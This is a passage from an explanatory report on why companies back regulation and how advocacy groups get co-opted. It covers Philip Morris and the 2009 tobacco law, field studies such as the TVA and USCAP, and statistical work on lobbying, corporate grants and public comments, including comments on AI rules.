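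Philip Morris publicly said it supported regulation because it wanted predictability. It had commissioned twelve focus groups, whose participants found business reasons for doing so more believable than moral ones. A manufacturer does benefit from stable rules, so the stated reason may be true, but it is poor evidence of the company's motives because the company chose it after testing which explanations people would believe.

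McDaniel and Malone used "societal alignment" as one of their first search terms. This would tend to turn up documents about the company's image, and may have made concern for its image look like a bigger motive than it was.

### The terms it wanted

Philip Morris gave members of Congress draft wording and supported two Republican bills in 2001, one from Representative Tom Davis and one from Senator Bill Frist. It tried to hide its involvement. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill, but its public relations firm appears to have written talking points for Davis to use in promoting it. Competitors opposed both bills, and a Philip Morris lawyer told one congressman that their opposition helped because it kept the effort from looking "pro-tobacco".

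The company also paid for polls that favoured a compromise. In one, pollsters first asked voters to choose between no further regulation and regulating the industry almost out of existence. They then offered a list of moderate measures close to the company's own proposals, and 70 per cent found them acceptable.

Neither bill became law. The table compares what the company sought at that time, according to McDaniel and Malone, with the law Congress passed in 2009.

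| Subject | What Philip Morris sought in 2000–2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 per cent of the pack | Required large picture warnings on the front and back |
| Nicotine and taste | No power to eliminate nicotine or make cigarettes unpalatable | Let the FDA reduce nicotine, though not to zero |
| "Light" and similar labels | Permission to keep using them | Banned them unless the FDA approves |
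| Reduced-risk products | Approval based on the benefit to individual smokers | Approval based on the effect on the whole population |
| State law | No repeal of the 1965 preemption clause, which also blocked some damages claims | Let states restrict advertising, but set a federal ceiling on product standards |
| Adults' right to smoke | No ban | Barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring a prescription |

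The 1965 clause had been one of Philip Morris's firmest demands. When Frist's staff drafted a repeal, the company's chief lobbyist told them Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any such bill.

By 2004 Philip Morris had accepted much of what it once refused. It endorsed a bill from Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine that the main health groups also supported, but the bill failed in a House-Senate conference. McDaniel and Malone suspect that the company knew the bill would fail and mainly wanted to be associated with the health groups. A company executive boasted that it had "partnered" with the groups, and they demanded that he stop. The suspicion was reasonable in 2005, but the company kept supporting the legislation until it passed, and a company that was bluffing would have had good reason to stop.

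### Why rivals opposed the 2009 Act

President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. Besides the provisions in the table, it banned most flavours in cigarettes except menthol, put into effect the FDA's 1996 limits on marketing to young people and charged manufacturers fees to pay for the agency's work. New products needed the FDA's approval, while those on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay on the market.

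Reynolds American and Lorillard opposed the law, which critics nicknamed the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Philip Morris made Marlboro and sold about half the country's cigarettes. Limits on advertising make it harder for other brands to win over Marlboro smokers, and slow approval keeps new products off the shelves. Reynolds was trying to build a market for new smokeless products. Lorillard made about nine-tenths of its sales from Newport, a menthol brand, and the law left the FDA free to ban menthol later. Glantz and colleagues thought that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris by preserving the existing market. This fits the theory that companies support regulation to raise their rivals' costs, but in the internal papers that McDaniel and Malone describe, Philip Morris wrote far more about its reputation than about its competitors.

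Health advocates also disagreed about the law. Its supporters had concluded that the FDA could gain authority over tobacco only if they compromised with the industry. Glantz and colleagues accepted that the law had many strengths, but objected to giving tobacco companies and growers three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. A judge had found in 2006 that the industry violated racketeering law, and an appeal court upheld her ruling three weeks before the Act passed. Glantz and colleagues also argued that advocates had settled the main terms when Republicans looked dominant and should have asked for more after the 2008 election.

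Their larger worry came from the precedent of 1965, when health advocates won warning labels but accepted federal preemption of state controls on advertising. Companies then used the labels as a defence in court. UCSF (2005) quoted Ruth Malone making a similar point about FDA approval. Philip Morris's own research found that 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

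### What the companies did afterwards

Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller firms sued within weeks of the Act's signing, arguing that its marketing and warning rules violated their freedom of speech. Philip Morris did not join them. An appeals court upheld most of the law in 2012, including the general requirement for picture warnings. In a separate case that year, another appeals court struck down the nine pictures the FDA had chosen.

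When the FDA issued new picture warnings in 2020, Reynolds and others sued again, and this time Philip Morris filed its own suit, returning to its 2001 demand for text-only warnings. A judge in Texas blocked the picture warnings in 2022, an appeals court reversed him in 2024, and he blocked them again on different grounds in January 2025. More than fifteen years after Congress required picture warnings, American cigarette packs still had none.

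The fight over menthol followed a similar course. In 2022 the FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes and received 175,000 comments. According to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026), researchers at Rutgers University found that 97 per cent were form letters against the ban. Nearly half used the same language as campaigns by Reynolds or Altria, Philip Morris's parent company. The Biden administration postponed the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The letters may have mattered less than one would expect from their number, because the White House also feared losing votes among Black smokers, most of whom smoke menthols.

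The FDA has since become more permissive about other products. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that looser regulation of new vapes and nicotine pouches could put hundreds more on sale. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that it was considering changes to its approval process for new tobacco products, which opponents were also challenging in a Texas court. Slow approval protected Philip Morris when it sold mostly cigarettes, but it is probably less welcome now that the large tobacco companies also want to sell pouches and vapes.

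### Strategic or sincere

Philip Morris seems to have sincerely preferred a mild law to none, because it expected regulation to improve its reputation, strengthen its position in court and keep its market stable. It held that preference after it won in the Supreme Court and under presidents of both parties. But its support for the stricter terms of the 2009 Act looks strategic, since it had fought several of them in 2001 and later sued over one. Like the car makers after 1966, it accepted a safety law and then resisted the most demanding rules that officials wrote under it.

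Other industries may not have the same reasons to ask for regulation. Cigarettes kill as many as half of their long-term users, so Philip Morris could not recover its reputation by making a safe product, as a car maker could. It also faced lawsuits from most of the states and dominated its market. A company with a better reputation and more competitors would gain less from being regulated by an agency like the FDA. Other companies are more likely to share Philip Morris's practice of giving legislators one reason and the board another, but few have had to release enough internal documents for anyone to check. Even the tobacco archive has few documents from 2003 and 2004, when Philip Morris made its largest concessions to the health groups.

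## Field studies of how advocates are co-opted

Philip Morris's internal papers show why the company wanted to be seen with health groups, but contain much less about how such partnerships affect the groups. Sociologists have studied the effects on advocates, usually by following an organisation for years. Much of their vocabulary comes from a study of a government agency.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

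Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams and supply electricity in a poor part of the American South. Local farm organisations distrusted federal projects and could have obstructed this one. The sociologist Philip Selznick did fieldwork at the agency in the early 1940s. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he called its solution co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to the organisation.

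In formal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders a public role because it needs legitimacy with the people they represent. Holdo's *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism* quotes Selznick's phrase that these outsiders share "the responsibility for power rather than power itself". In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly gives a powerful interest group a real say in its decisions because that group could seriously harm it.

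The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shared responsibility with some groups and power with others. Farmers' associations across the valley helped to run its programmes but had little influence over policy. The state agricultural colleges and the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke mainly for better-off farmers, largely controlled the agency's farm programme. The TVA then sided with the colleges and the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies, including one that helped tenant farmers. It also gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

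The TVA, which had set out to absorb its critics, therefore ended up changing its own aims. The Farm Bureau wasn't co-opted in the sense used here, because it got a great deal in return for its cooperation. Holdo likewise reserves "co-optation" for the formal version. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's history, gives more weight to open conflict and, according to its publisher's description, identifies "ruthless domination" as important to the TVA's early development. Quietly absorbing critics was probably only part of how the agency survived.

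Selznick's distinction is still useful when a company invites an advocate onto a panel. She can ask whether the company would offer her the seat if it had to keep her membership secret. If it wouldn't, it probably wants her name more than her advice.

### How often groups are co-opted

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) is the usual source for how often co-optation happens. He randomly selected 53 American groups from hundreds that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it represented, and whether those people gained new advantages.

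| | Won new advantages | Did not win new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted as a spokesman** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Gamson uses "preemption" for cases where opponents granted some of what a group wanted without ever dealing with the group. This is unrelated to the legal sense of the word, in which federal law overrides state law.

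Of the 25 groups that gained acceptance, 20 (80 per cent) also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the other 28 (21 per cent). Groups that talked to their opponents did better, but this doesn't prove that talking helped. Acceptance may simply be a sign of strength, since a strong group is more likely to get both a meeting and a concession.

The figure of five may also be too low. According to Fuller's review of research on nonviolent action, Gamson counted a group as successful if it achieved most or all of the advantages it sought. A group that lowered its demands during negotiations and then got what it asked for could count as a success, even though co-optation often works this way.

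In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed 53 American groups statistically and found that those with many strong alliances tended to do better than those fighting alone. Groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. Fuller adds that internal divisions reduce a group's chances. A company can therefore gain by dividing its critics, even if none of them change their views.

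### Gradual absorption

*A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces how co-optation developed in American community mediation. The movement began in the late 1970s, when activists set up centres to settle disputes outside a court system they considered slow, expensive and unresponsive. They also wanted to train local people and give neighbourhoods control over their own conflicts. Over the next 25 years, the centres came to work closely with the courts they were meant to replace.

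The model has four stages, each with several steps. First, a movement starts working with an institution, which then adopts the movement's language and methods. The institution next absorbs some of the movement's people and programmes, and finally the movement's own goals change. For example, a mediation centre might accept cases from a judge because it needs them, then accept court money to handle more, and eventually measure its success by how many cases it keeps out of court. This can happen even when the staff could defend each decision and nobody intended the result.

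Coy and Hedeen found different degrees of co-optation within the same movement, so co-optation can stop partway. They suggest that scholars of other movements may find their model useful in whole or in part. That caution is justified, because they based the model on the history of one movement, and courts have less reason than a regulated company to want their critics weakened.

Alexa Trumpy's *Subject to Negotiation* (2008) studied how co-optation happens when movements deal with corporations. According to Holdo, Trumpy does not assume that co-opted challengers must end up defending their alliance to survive politically. This matters because a company can influence what a group does without taking it over.

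### How a tie changes what advocates do

Access to executives gives an advocate early information and something to show her members. She may lose both if she attacks the company in public, so she has a reason to complain privately first and to keep quiet about smaller matters. An outsider would notice only that she issues fewer press releases. Access can also improve her criticism, because she learns which of the company's objections its own engineers believe.

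Funding can change a group's behaviour without changing anyone's opinion. Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, took more than $25 million from donors in the gas industry for its campaign against coal. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy. The club's director, Carl Pope, already thought gas was a useful bridge away from coal. But the money enlarged the coal campaign, which suited gas companies, while some local members were fighting gas drilling near their homes. Pope's successor, Michael Brune, ended the donations in 2010, and the club later campaigned against gas too.

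When staff move between a group and a company, they take knowledge with them. If the campaigner who drafted the demand for annual boiler inspections takes a job at Aldous & Pike, she knows which demands her former colleagues would give up first, and her replacement must negotiate against a friend. Those who stay may also start to see the company as a future employer. An engineer who leaves the company for the group, however, may be the only person there who can tell whether the company's test results are plausible.

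Relying on company data is a problem because the company chooses what to share. From 2012, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) organised a series of studies of methane leaks from the American gas industry. Some required companies to let researchers onto their sites, and critics of an early study pointed out that careful companies were the most likely to volunteer. But the researchers also took measurements from aircraft and public roads, which needed no one's permission and made the company data much less risky to rely on. In 2018 they concluded that emissions were about 60 per cent higher than the government's estimate, and EDF used this to argue for stricter rules.

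Long negotiations also narrow a group's agenda, because negotiators spend their time on points that might be settled and put the others aside. A group may keep a demand on its website for years after the last person working on it has moved to another project. To detect that change, researchers also need to look at what its staff work on, its lawsuits and its testimony, not only its published demands.

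A company can influence legislators by making a separate deal with a moderate advocacy group. A senator who wants to support a bill often needs to say that environmentalists support it too, and one respected group's endorsement may be enough. Suppose five groups would accept a law that removed at least 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of a danger, respectively. A company that needs only one endorsement can offer 40 per cent and ignore the other four groups. Stricter groups can also help the moderate one by making its terms look reasonable, an effect researchers have tested in experiments.

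*Managing Protest* (Balsiger, 2014) lists compromise and sidestepping as different ways a company can respond to protest. When a company and an advocacy group announce a partnership, outsiders may not be able to tell which it is until they see what the company does next.

### Cooperation that keeps a group independent

Holdo (2019), in *Cooptation and non-cooptation*, questioned the assumption that powerful people always want to absorb their critics, and he developed the argument in a later book. A leader who lacks public trust can gain some from a movement that people trust, but only while they see the movement as independent. Holdo calls this arrangement "conditional cooperation" because the movement helps only as long as it gets something in return.

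His main example is Martin Luther King's dealings with President Lyndon Johnson. In January 1965, King told Johnson that the only Southern states Johnson had lost were five where fewer than 40 per cent of black residents had registered to vote. Johnson had won 94 per cent of the black vote, so he had his own reason to want a voting rights law, but he lacked the votes in Congress. The activist John Lewis recalled that Johnson in effect told the movement to "make me do it". King continued to organise marches, and later used his standing to oppose Johnson's war in Vietnam.

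Egypt's Tamarod movement emerged from the youth protests of the Arab Spring, but its leaders supported the military coup against President Mohamed Morsi. This tied their reputation to the new government's. When the government banned another youth movement that had helped organise the original protests, Tamarod approved.

Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, argue that the powerful often have good reason to protect a challenger's independence. This can apply to companies, since an endorsement is nearly worthless if everyone thinks the group giving it has been co-opted. But a company may need the endorsement only until Congress votes, whereas a mayor or president needs public trust for years. Holdo (2020), in *Power Games*, says that the choice to protect a group's independence depends on whether legitimacy seems useful to the people in power. A group should therefore expect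 the most respect just before a vote, and should get any promises in writing by then.

### The US Climate Action Partnership

In January 2007, ten companies and four environmental organisations formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to seek a federal limit on greenhouse gases. The companies included General Electric, Duke Energy, DuPont and BP America, and the environmental organisations included EDF and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Two years later, the expanded coalition published a detailed plan for cap-and-trade, and the 2009 House climate bill drew heavily on it.

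The plan aimed to cut emissions by 14 to 20 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020 and by 80 per cent by 2050. In exchange for supporting a binding limit, companies would receive many permits free at first. They could also meet part of their obligation by paying for cuts elsewhere, such as in forests, known as offsets. The National Wildlife Federation left the group rather than endorse the plan. Many environmentalists wanted the government to sell every permit, as Barack Obama had promised during his campaign.

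The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour. The Senate never voted on it. BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, while the bill's supporters were still looking for votes.

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, analysed the defeat in *Naming the Problem* (2013). She argued that USCAP's members had expected business support to bring Republican votes, although Republican politicians and voters had been turning against climate action since about 2007. The coalition had negotiated skilfully in Washington but had no organised support in most of the country. Supporters of health reform had built a national network of unions and community groups that pressed Congress from the left while others bargained in Washington. Skocpol thought the next climate bill should return the money from permits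 to citizens to give them a reason to fight for it.

Joseph Romm, who edited the blog Climate Progress, replied that she let President Obama off too lightly for not fighting for the bill. Defenders of the partnership could also object that the comparison with health reform is unfair. Health reform passed the Senate in December 2009 with exactly 60 votes, all from Democrats and their allies. Climate policy divided Democrats by region, and 44 House Democrats had voted against the climate bill. A larger movement might have frightened some of them, but they would still have represented districts with coal mines.

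Skocpol's criticism of the strategy is persuasive, but a group can choose a bad strategy without being co-opted. EDF had promoted emissions trading since the 1980s, long before the partnership existed, so it did not adopt the idea to please its new partners. Accepting free permits and offsets looks more like a retreat, at least for groups that had wanted all the permits to be sold. It is doubtful that the companies conceded as much. They publicly supported a binding limit, which was a significant change for several of them. But BP and ConocoPhillips also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against the bill, and both companies left the partnership before the bill's fate was settled.

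### The chemicals law of 2016

The environmental groups that negotiated over chemicals at least got a law. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without any new tests. The act was so hard to use that in 1991 a court overturned most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos. States then began restricting chemicals themselves, which gave manufacturers a reason to want a stronger federal law, provided it limited what states could do.

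Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, spent years introducting strict bills that did not pass. In May 2013, shortly before his death, he agreed on a weaker one with a Republican, David Vitter. EDF worked to improve this bill and in 2015 supported its successor. Most other environmental and health groups working on the issue opposed the new version, including the Environmental Working Group and Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a coalition of several hundred organisations. Their suspicions grew when Hearst Newspapers reported that a draft's computer file listed the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, as its source. The office of Senator Tom Udall, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, said the council was one of many groups that had commented on the draft.

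Democratic senators who shared the critics' concerns then negotiated changes, including one that let states enforce rules identical to federal ones. Congress passed the final Act in 2016 with large majorities from both parties.

The environmental side won deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and an easier way for the agency to order tests. The agency now had to ignore cost when judging whether a chemical was dangerous, and to take account of people at special risk, such as workers and children. It also had to reach a decision on each new chemical before it could be sold. Industry won partial preemption of state rules. States generally can't impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the agency studies it, and a final federal decision usually displaces state rules covering the same risks. Many older state restrictions survived. Companies also got a single national regulator,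 which could reassure customers that products were safe.

EDF accepted limits on states that Lautenberg's earlier bills had not contained, but the federal government gained substantial new powers in return, which makes this look like a compromise. EDF also remained willing to oppose the agency in court. After the Trump administration appointed a former American Chemistry Council official to a senior post in the agency's chemicals office in 2017, EDF sued over one of the new rules and won in part. In 2024 the agency used the Act to ban chrysotile asbestos, the only form still imported into the United States.

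The groups that refused to support the bill also deserve some credit, because their opposition gave Democratic senators more reason to demand changes and gave EDF more to bargain with. But without EDF's willingness to bargain, Republicans and industry might have concluded that no concession would ever win environmentalists' support.

### The case for engagement

Advocates who work with companies do so because negotiations usually go ahead without them. Matthew Myers gave this reason for joining the tobacco talks. An advocate who stays out keeps her reputation but loses the chance to change the agreement. Holdo presents this as a real dilemma for citizens, because taking part may help sustain an unjust system and refusing may mean missing a rare opportunity.

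They also point out that a weaker law now can do more good than a stronger one later. Suppose a moderate law would prevent 500 deaths a year and a strict one 1,000. If the strict law would take ten more years to pass, the moderate one would prevent 5,000 deaths before the strict one took effect. The strict law would need another ten years to catch up, and in the meantime legislators might strengthen the moderate one. Opponents reply that a moderate law can use up the political pressure for a better one. They have a point, since Congress left the 1976 chemicals law largely unchanged for forty years.

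Engagement can also produce knowledge that outsiders could not get on their own, as some of the methane studies did. Once a chief executive has publicly endorsed a limit, advocates can quote her when her company lobbies against it. Her endorsement may also divide an industry that would otherwise oppose the limit together.

Finally, engaged advocates object to the accusation itself. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, reports some scholars' complaint that the idea of co-optation judges activists by moral categories unconnected to the activists' own experience of politics. A negotiator who has spent three years winning a testing requirement may reasonably resent hearing that she has sold out, especially from a group that won nothing. But her supporters can't hold her to account if no one may ask whether her judgement has changed. Guevara Fino wants scholars to engage with the morality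 of co-optation rather than separate it from politics.

### A test for co-optation

An advocacy group may have been co-opted if it reduces its demands after forming a tie with a company and the company concedes little in return. But a weak group may get little however honestly it negotiates, so a fair test also requires estimating whether the group would have won more without the tie.

Researchers can often tell whether a tie to a company made an advocacy group demand less by comparing the group with similar groups that had no such tie. Suppose a group with a corporate partner lowers the emissions cut it demands from 40 per cent to 25, while similar groups without partners go from 40 to 30. An election or a recession may explain the ten points that all the groups gave up, leaving five to attribute to the partnership. But if the first group's deal forced the others to lower their demands too,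 the partnership's true effect is larger than five points.

Researchers have a much harder time establishing what the group would have won without the tie. Congress considered the 2009 climate bill only once, during a recession and with a particular Senate, so nobody can observe what would have happened if EDF had stayed out of the negotiations. Comparing groups that negotiate to groups that refuse doesn't solve the problem, because the two kinds of group differ from the start. Some groups negotiate because they are already losing, which makes negotiation look worse than it is. Companies also prefer partners with moderate demands, so a weak agreement may reflect the company's choice of partner more than any pressure on that partner.

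Small differences in judgement can also change whether a group should negotiate. Suppose negotiating gives it a 60 per cent chance of a law worth 50, and holding out gives it a 25 per cent chance of a law worth 100. On average, negotiating is worth 30 and holding out 25. If the chance of winning the stricter law were 35 per cent, holding out would be worth 35 and would be the better choice. No political adviser can estimate the chances of a single bill that precisely.

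EDF's influence on the chemicals law is also hard to judge, because the final terms probably depended on one group negotiating and others refusing. If EDF's bargaining position came partly from its critics, it makes little sense to ask what it would have won alone. The assessment also depends on the date, since the Act looked worse for environmentalists in 2017, when a former industry official was shaping the rules, than in 2024, when the agency banned asbestos.

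A group can make the test easier for its supporters to apply by publishing, before talks begin, its minimum terms and the events that would make it leave. This may get it a slightly worse bargain, since the company learns how little it has to offer. A group that fears this could instead give the terms to a few trusted outsiders to publish after the talks end.

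## Statistics and experiments on lobbying, donations and voluntary pledges

Although researchers can't rerun a single bill under different conditions, they can compare thousands of other decisions, or tell randomly chosen people different things about a company and see how their opinions differ.

Lobbying records can mislead about a company's influence because companies choose when to lobby. Suppose Aldous & Pike, the imaginary boiler maker, ignores nine inspection bills that have no chance and campaigns hard against a tenth, which passes anyway. The only bill it fought is the only one that became law, so its lobbying looks counterproductive, even if it nearly defeated the bill. A company that lobbies only for amendments legislators already like will look more powerful than it is. When both sides spend heavily, their efforts may cancel out, and lobbying will appear to have no effect. The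 records are also incomplete. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hall of Mirrors* that US lobbyists must disclose their clients, payments, topics and the bodies they contacted, but not what they said.

### How often lobbying changes policy

To avoid studying only famous fights, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports, giving the busiest a higher chance of selection, and asked each one about the issue he or she had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues for four years, and policy did not change at all on about six in ten. They also found almost no relationship between a side's resources and its success.

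They had two explanations. Rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side, so the sides are more evenly matched than their individual members. Existing policy also reflects earlier fights, and anyone who wants to change it has to overcome whatever advantages the winners gained. Most proposals fail, so an industry's opposition to a safety bill may have contributed little to its defeat.

The sample's main weakness is that it includes only issues lobbyists were working on. If an industry had kept a problem off the agenda completely, no lobbyist would have mentioned it. The finding that money rarely changes the law is also not very reassuring if current law already suits business.

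According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians often credit advocacy groups with significant policy changes, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. This may partly reflect what historians write about, since a company that prevents a policy change leaves few events to describe.

### Putting a number on the 2009 climate bill

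Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, tried to measure how lobbying affected the 2009 cap-and-trade bill known as Waxman-Markey. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, puts this at roughly 14 per cent of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

The researchers first had to establish which companies would gain or lose from the bill. They compared the companies' share prices with prices in a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law, rather than relying on what the companies said. If the prediction market's estimate of the bill's chances rises by ten percentage points, and a company's shares fall by 0.5 per cent more than the wider stock market explains, investors expect the law to cost that company about 5 per cent of its value. Vormedal and Meckling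 inferred companies' interests from their fuel mix or the cars they sold. Share prices can also reflect costs that an outside researcher would overlook, though they are still only investors' guesses.

Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. Expected winners, including General Electric, spent about as much as expected losers such as Marathon Oil and Ford, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chances of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent. An earlier estimate put the global climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, and they attributed 13 per cent of it, about $60 billion, to lobbying.

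The figure of 13 points is less precise than it looks because it comes from a game-theoretic model of how companies compete for influence, not from observing how senators voted with and without lobbying. McMahon explains in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the data cover only companies listed on the stock market, which did about 86 per cent of the spending, and cannot rule out other events as a cause of the price changes. A related paper, summarised on the *Ashwin Rode* page of EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, puts the effect at up to 12 points and the cost at $45 billion. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, because opponents of a bill need to stop it at only one stage, while supporters have to get it through all of them.

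Meng and Rode could not establish why companies that stood to lose from the US climate bill lobbied more effectively (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). Those companies may have organised better or known more about the bill's consequences.

Meng and Rode's model also bears on the argument over USCAP, the coalition whose environmental members accepted free permits for companies. They calculated that giving more free permits to carefully chosen companies would have weakened the opposition and raised the bill's chances. *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, an earlier paper by Meng, found that industries entitled to free permits did better under the bill. The environmental groups' concession may therefore have been a sensible way to win votes, though it would also have taught companies that they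 can gain by threatening to oppose a bill.

### Comments on agency rules

US agencies publish their draft rules and the comments on them, so researchers can see what each group requested and what the agency changed.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them, comparing what commenters wanted with how the agency changed its draft rules. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

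This design may understate business influence because it misses any concession that an industry won before the agency published its draft. It may also overstate that influence when an agency follows a company's comment because the comment is right. Companies often know more than anyone else about what a rule will cost and whether a test will work.

Later research has not settled the question. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, but attention from the president did not have this effect. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House budget office. Rules were more likely to change during review if only business groups had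 lobbied, but not if only public interest groups had. However, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, review several studies that used computers to analyse large numbers of comments. Those studies found at best a weak association between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, in research described in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond most to coalitions of very different organisations. A company may therefore do better by commenting jointly with charities than by commenting alone.

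### Grants that come just before a comment

Bertrand and colleagues asked whether companies use donations to get that support. They collected comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with grants from the charitable foundations of large companies. Their sample contained 892 companies that had commented at least once and about 11,000 non-profits that had commented and received a grant. They tested whether non-profits commented on the same rules as their donors, whether they used similar words, and whether agencies then gave the donors more attention.

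Companies give money to groups that already agree with them, so comparing these groups with other non-profits can make a grant look influential when it changed nothing. For example, a drug company and a patients' group that have always wanted faster approval of new medicines will often comment on the same rules and make the same points, with or without a grant.

To separate the effect of a grant from that of a long-standing shared view, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and non-profit with its own record in other years. If grants matter, a drug company and a patients' group should comment on the same rules more often soon after a grant, whereas a long-standing shared view would lead them to do so equally often in years with and without one. Averaged over every possible pair and year, a company and a non-profit commented on the same rule in 0.175 per cent of cases. A grant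 in the same year or the year before raised this rate by 76 per cent, or by 46 per cent when the researchers also allowed for years in which the company or the non-profit was unusually active.

They then checked grants made the year after a comment. These grants can't have paid for writing the comment, but they should still predict it if both result from a shared interest. In the strictest version of the test, later grants had no association with commenting on the same rule. This counts against the shared-interest explanation, and also against the possibility that companies usually reward helpful comments afterwards.

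The evidence on wording is weaker. After a recent grant, a non-profit's and its donor's comments were more similar to each other than the pair's other comments were, by 6 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much similarity normally varies). This difference is small and only borderline statistically significant. The researchers also checked whether the comments used similar words to say opposite things, and found no sign of it.

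An agency's published discussion of a final rule was closer to a donor's comment, by 16 per cent of a standard deviation, when a recent grantee of the donor had also commented. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the donor 33 per cent more often in these cases. But in Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, as described by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Donors may therefore be getting a more careful reply to their comments without any change to the rule in their favour.

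The test of timing does not rule out one innocent explanation. A company might see a rule coming, look for non-profits that already share its view of that rule, and fund them so that they can afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies can choose non-profits so precisely, but they also describe large companies' Washington offices as monitoring agencies daily, which such targeting would require. Either way, the agency would be misled, because it would count the comment as independent support without knowing about the grant.

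The influence is much clearer in some individual cases. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power & Light. In 2014 the branch filed comments that supported the utility's position and repeated its lobbying material word for word. The NAACP's St. Louis branch criticised coal in comments to the EPA and lost its funding from Peabody Coal. In 2019 the national office warned local branches about such donations. These cases became public through leaks, lawsuits and journalism, so they may not be typical.

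Companies gave about $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as they did, equal to nearly half of what they spent lobbying the agencies in the study. Only some of this money was meant to buy influence. In an earlier study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Both figures are incomplete because companies can also give directly instead of through a foundation, and those gifts are even harder to trace.

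The patients' group may have wanted the same thing all along and just said so more often, so none of this quite proves co-optation.

### Public comments on AI rules

Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, which scholars call information capture. After they removed duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and unusable files, 2,664 comments remained, 709 of them from businesses. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited and checked the results against hand-labelled comments.

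Businesses cited less evidence than any other group except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues also checked whether commenters cited their own work. Businesses were no more likely to do this than other commenters, and 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of the articles had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. This difference is a weak basis for criticism, because it comes from only 117 citations and AI researchers routinely publish their work before review.

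The results are evidence against one kind of capture, but not against capture in general. A company that can meet officials privately doesn't need to cite many sources, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They also count trade associations separately from their member companies. The associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave detailed legal argument to their associations.

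The title refers to "honest brokers", who widen the choices available to officials, whereas advocates narrow them. Tran and colleagues give civil society groups this role because the groups cited many kinds of sources. The data don't establish this, since a group can cite many kinds of sources in support of one fixed position. The study didn't examine who funded the commenters or what they used their citations to argue. *Hall of Mirrors* shows that a researcher can't assume a non-profit's comment is independent of the industry. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure any effect on regulators, because many of the proposals have not led to rules.

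### Whether voluntary programmes work, and whether they delay laws

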